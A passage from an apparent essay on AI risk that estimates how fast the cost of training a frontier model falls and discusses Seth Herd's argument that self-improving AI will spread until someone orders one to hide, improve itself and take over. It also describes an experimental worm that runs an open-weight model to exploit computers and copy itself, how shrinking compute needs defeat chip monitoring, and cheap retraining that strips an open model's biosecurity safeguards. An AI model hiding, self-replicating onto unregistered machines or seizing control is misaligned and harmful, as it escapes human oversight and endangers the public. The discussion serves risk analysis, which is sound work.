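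Training a model from scratch is also getting cheaper. If the cost of a $1 billion project fell by two-thirds every year, it would reach $1 million in about 6.3 years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues' 2026 calculation of an intelligence explosion started from a faster rate, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months.

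| Time for the cost to halve | Fall in cost per year | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11.6 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 6.6 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4.2 |
| 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 3.7 |

The last row uses the newest rate, so 3.7 years is probably the best current guess, if the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls as fast as Chan and colleagues estimate that software improves. The older estimate uses more data, but that data ends in 2023.

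The calculation leaves out several things that would lengthen the wait. A small group may not know the leading companies' methods, and it would have to pay for experts and failed experiments. Computers may also become more expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes, calculates that a chip able to do a human software engineer's job could rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. A 15-fold rise would add about a year and a half to the last row.

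Free models shorten the wait much more. A group that downloads a model pays only to run and alter it, so it could save several years if a company published just one leading model. If AI speeds up AI research, costs could fall faster than any of these rates.

A model that costs $1 million by then would only match today's leading models. It could still be dangerous, depending on how well the rest of the world has prepared.

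### The argument that self-improving AI will spread

These trends lead some people to think that someone careless or hostile will eventually have a self-improving AI, even if the first builders are careful. Seth Herd makes this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, and it is especially gloomy because he assumes that alignment works:

1. The first general AIs will probably follow the orders of whoever controls them.
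2. Their owners could use them to stop everyone else from building one. But that might require sabotage and mass surveillance, and could start a nuclear war, so they may hesitate.
3. More and more people then get AIs that can improve themselves.
4. Someone tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. The first to attack probably wins.

Herd worries that the worst people would attack first, because decent people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction. He thinks humanity might survive for a while with a handful of such AIs, as it has with nine nuclear powers, but not with a growing number.

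One commenter argued that if the first attack would win, the first owner could also stop everyone else, so the second step can't be as hard as Herd suggests. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody enough for people to put it off. After the discussion, he decided that the first owners would probably try to stop the others before the technology spread. That would make the spread less likely, but only by giving one group enormous power over everyone else, which Hanson had objected to in 2012.

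Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone taking over the world. A powerful AI could help people discover cheap ways to cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards wouldn't stay in place. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars.

There are three main replies to the argument.

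Governments can monitor computing power. If training a dangerous self-improving system took 30,000 chips and three months, a government that tracked chip sales and electricity use would have a good chance of finding the chips. But if the computing power needed fell 2.8-fold a year, after five years the same job would take about 170 chips, which would fit in one room. If it fell 6.3-fold a year, the job would take about three chips.

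Monitoring therefore gives only temporary protection, which lasts longer if research on making AI cheaper also slows down. It also works badly against people who steal computing power. Clark describes an experimental computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits, for an overall success rate of about 37%. The model fits on a single chip, and no company can switch it off. The worm doesn't improve its own model, but a self-improving system could use the same method to take over computers that aren't registered to its owner.

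One reply is that careful organisations will always have the best AIs and could use them to spot and stop a dangerous newcomer. Faster progress would help them, since a six-month lead gives about a threefold advantage when capability doubles every 3.6 months and a 64-fold one when it doubles every month. However, the speed limit is supposed to prevent such fast progress. The reply also assumes that the leaders are careful and that nobody steals their models. Even a large lead doesn't guarantee protection, because a weaker AI may be strong enough to help someone make a virus.

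*Defenders will have AI too.* Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. Nielsen calls a broader version of this argument the best reply, namely that institutions have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose and would have powerful AI to help. He answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

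Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders who get to use a company's new model first have perhaps 6 to 12 months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. That could work well for software, where a fix can reach millions of computers in a day, although many owners are slow to install it. It would work less well against a new biological virus, because even if an AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions of people.
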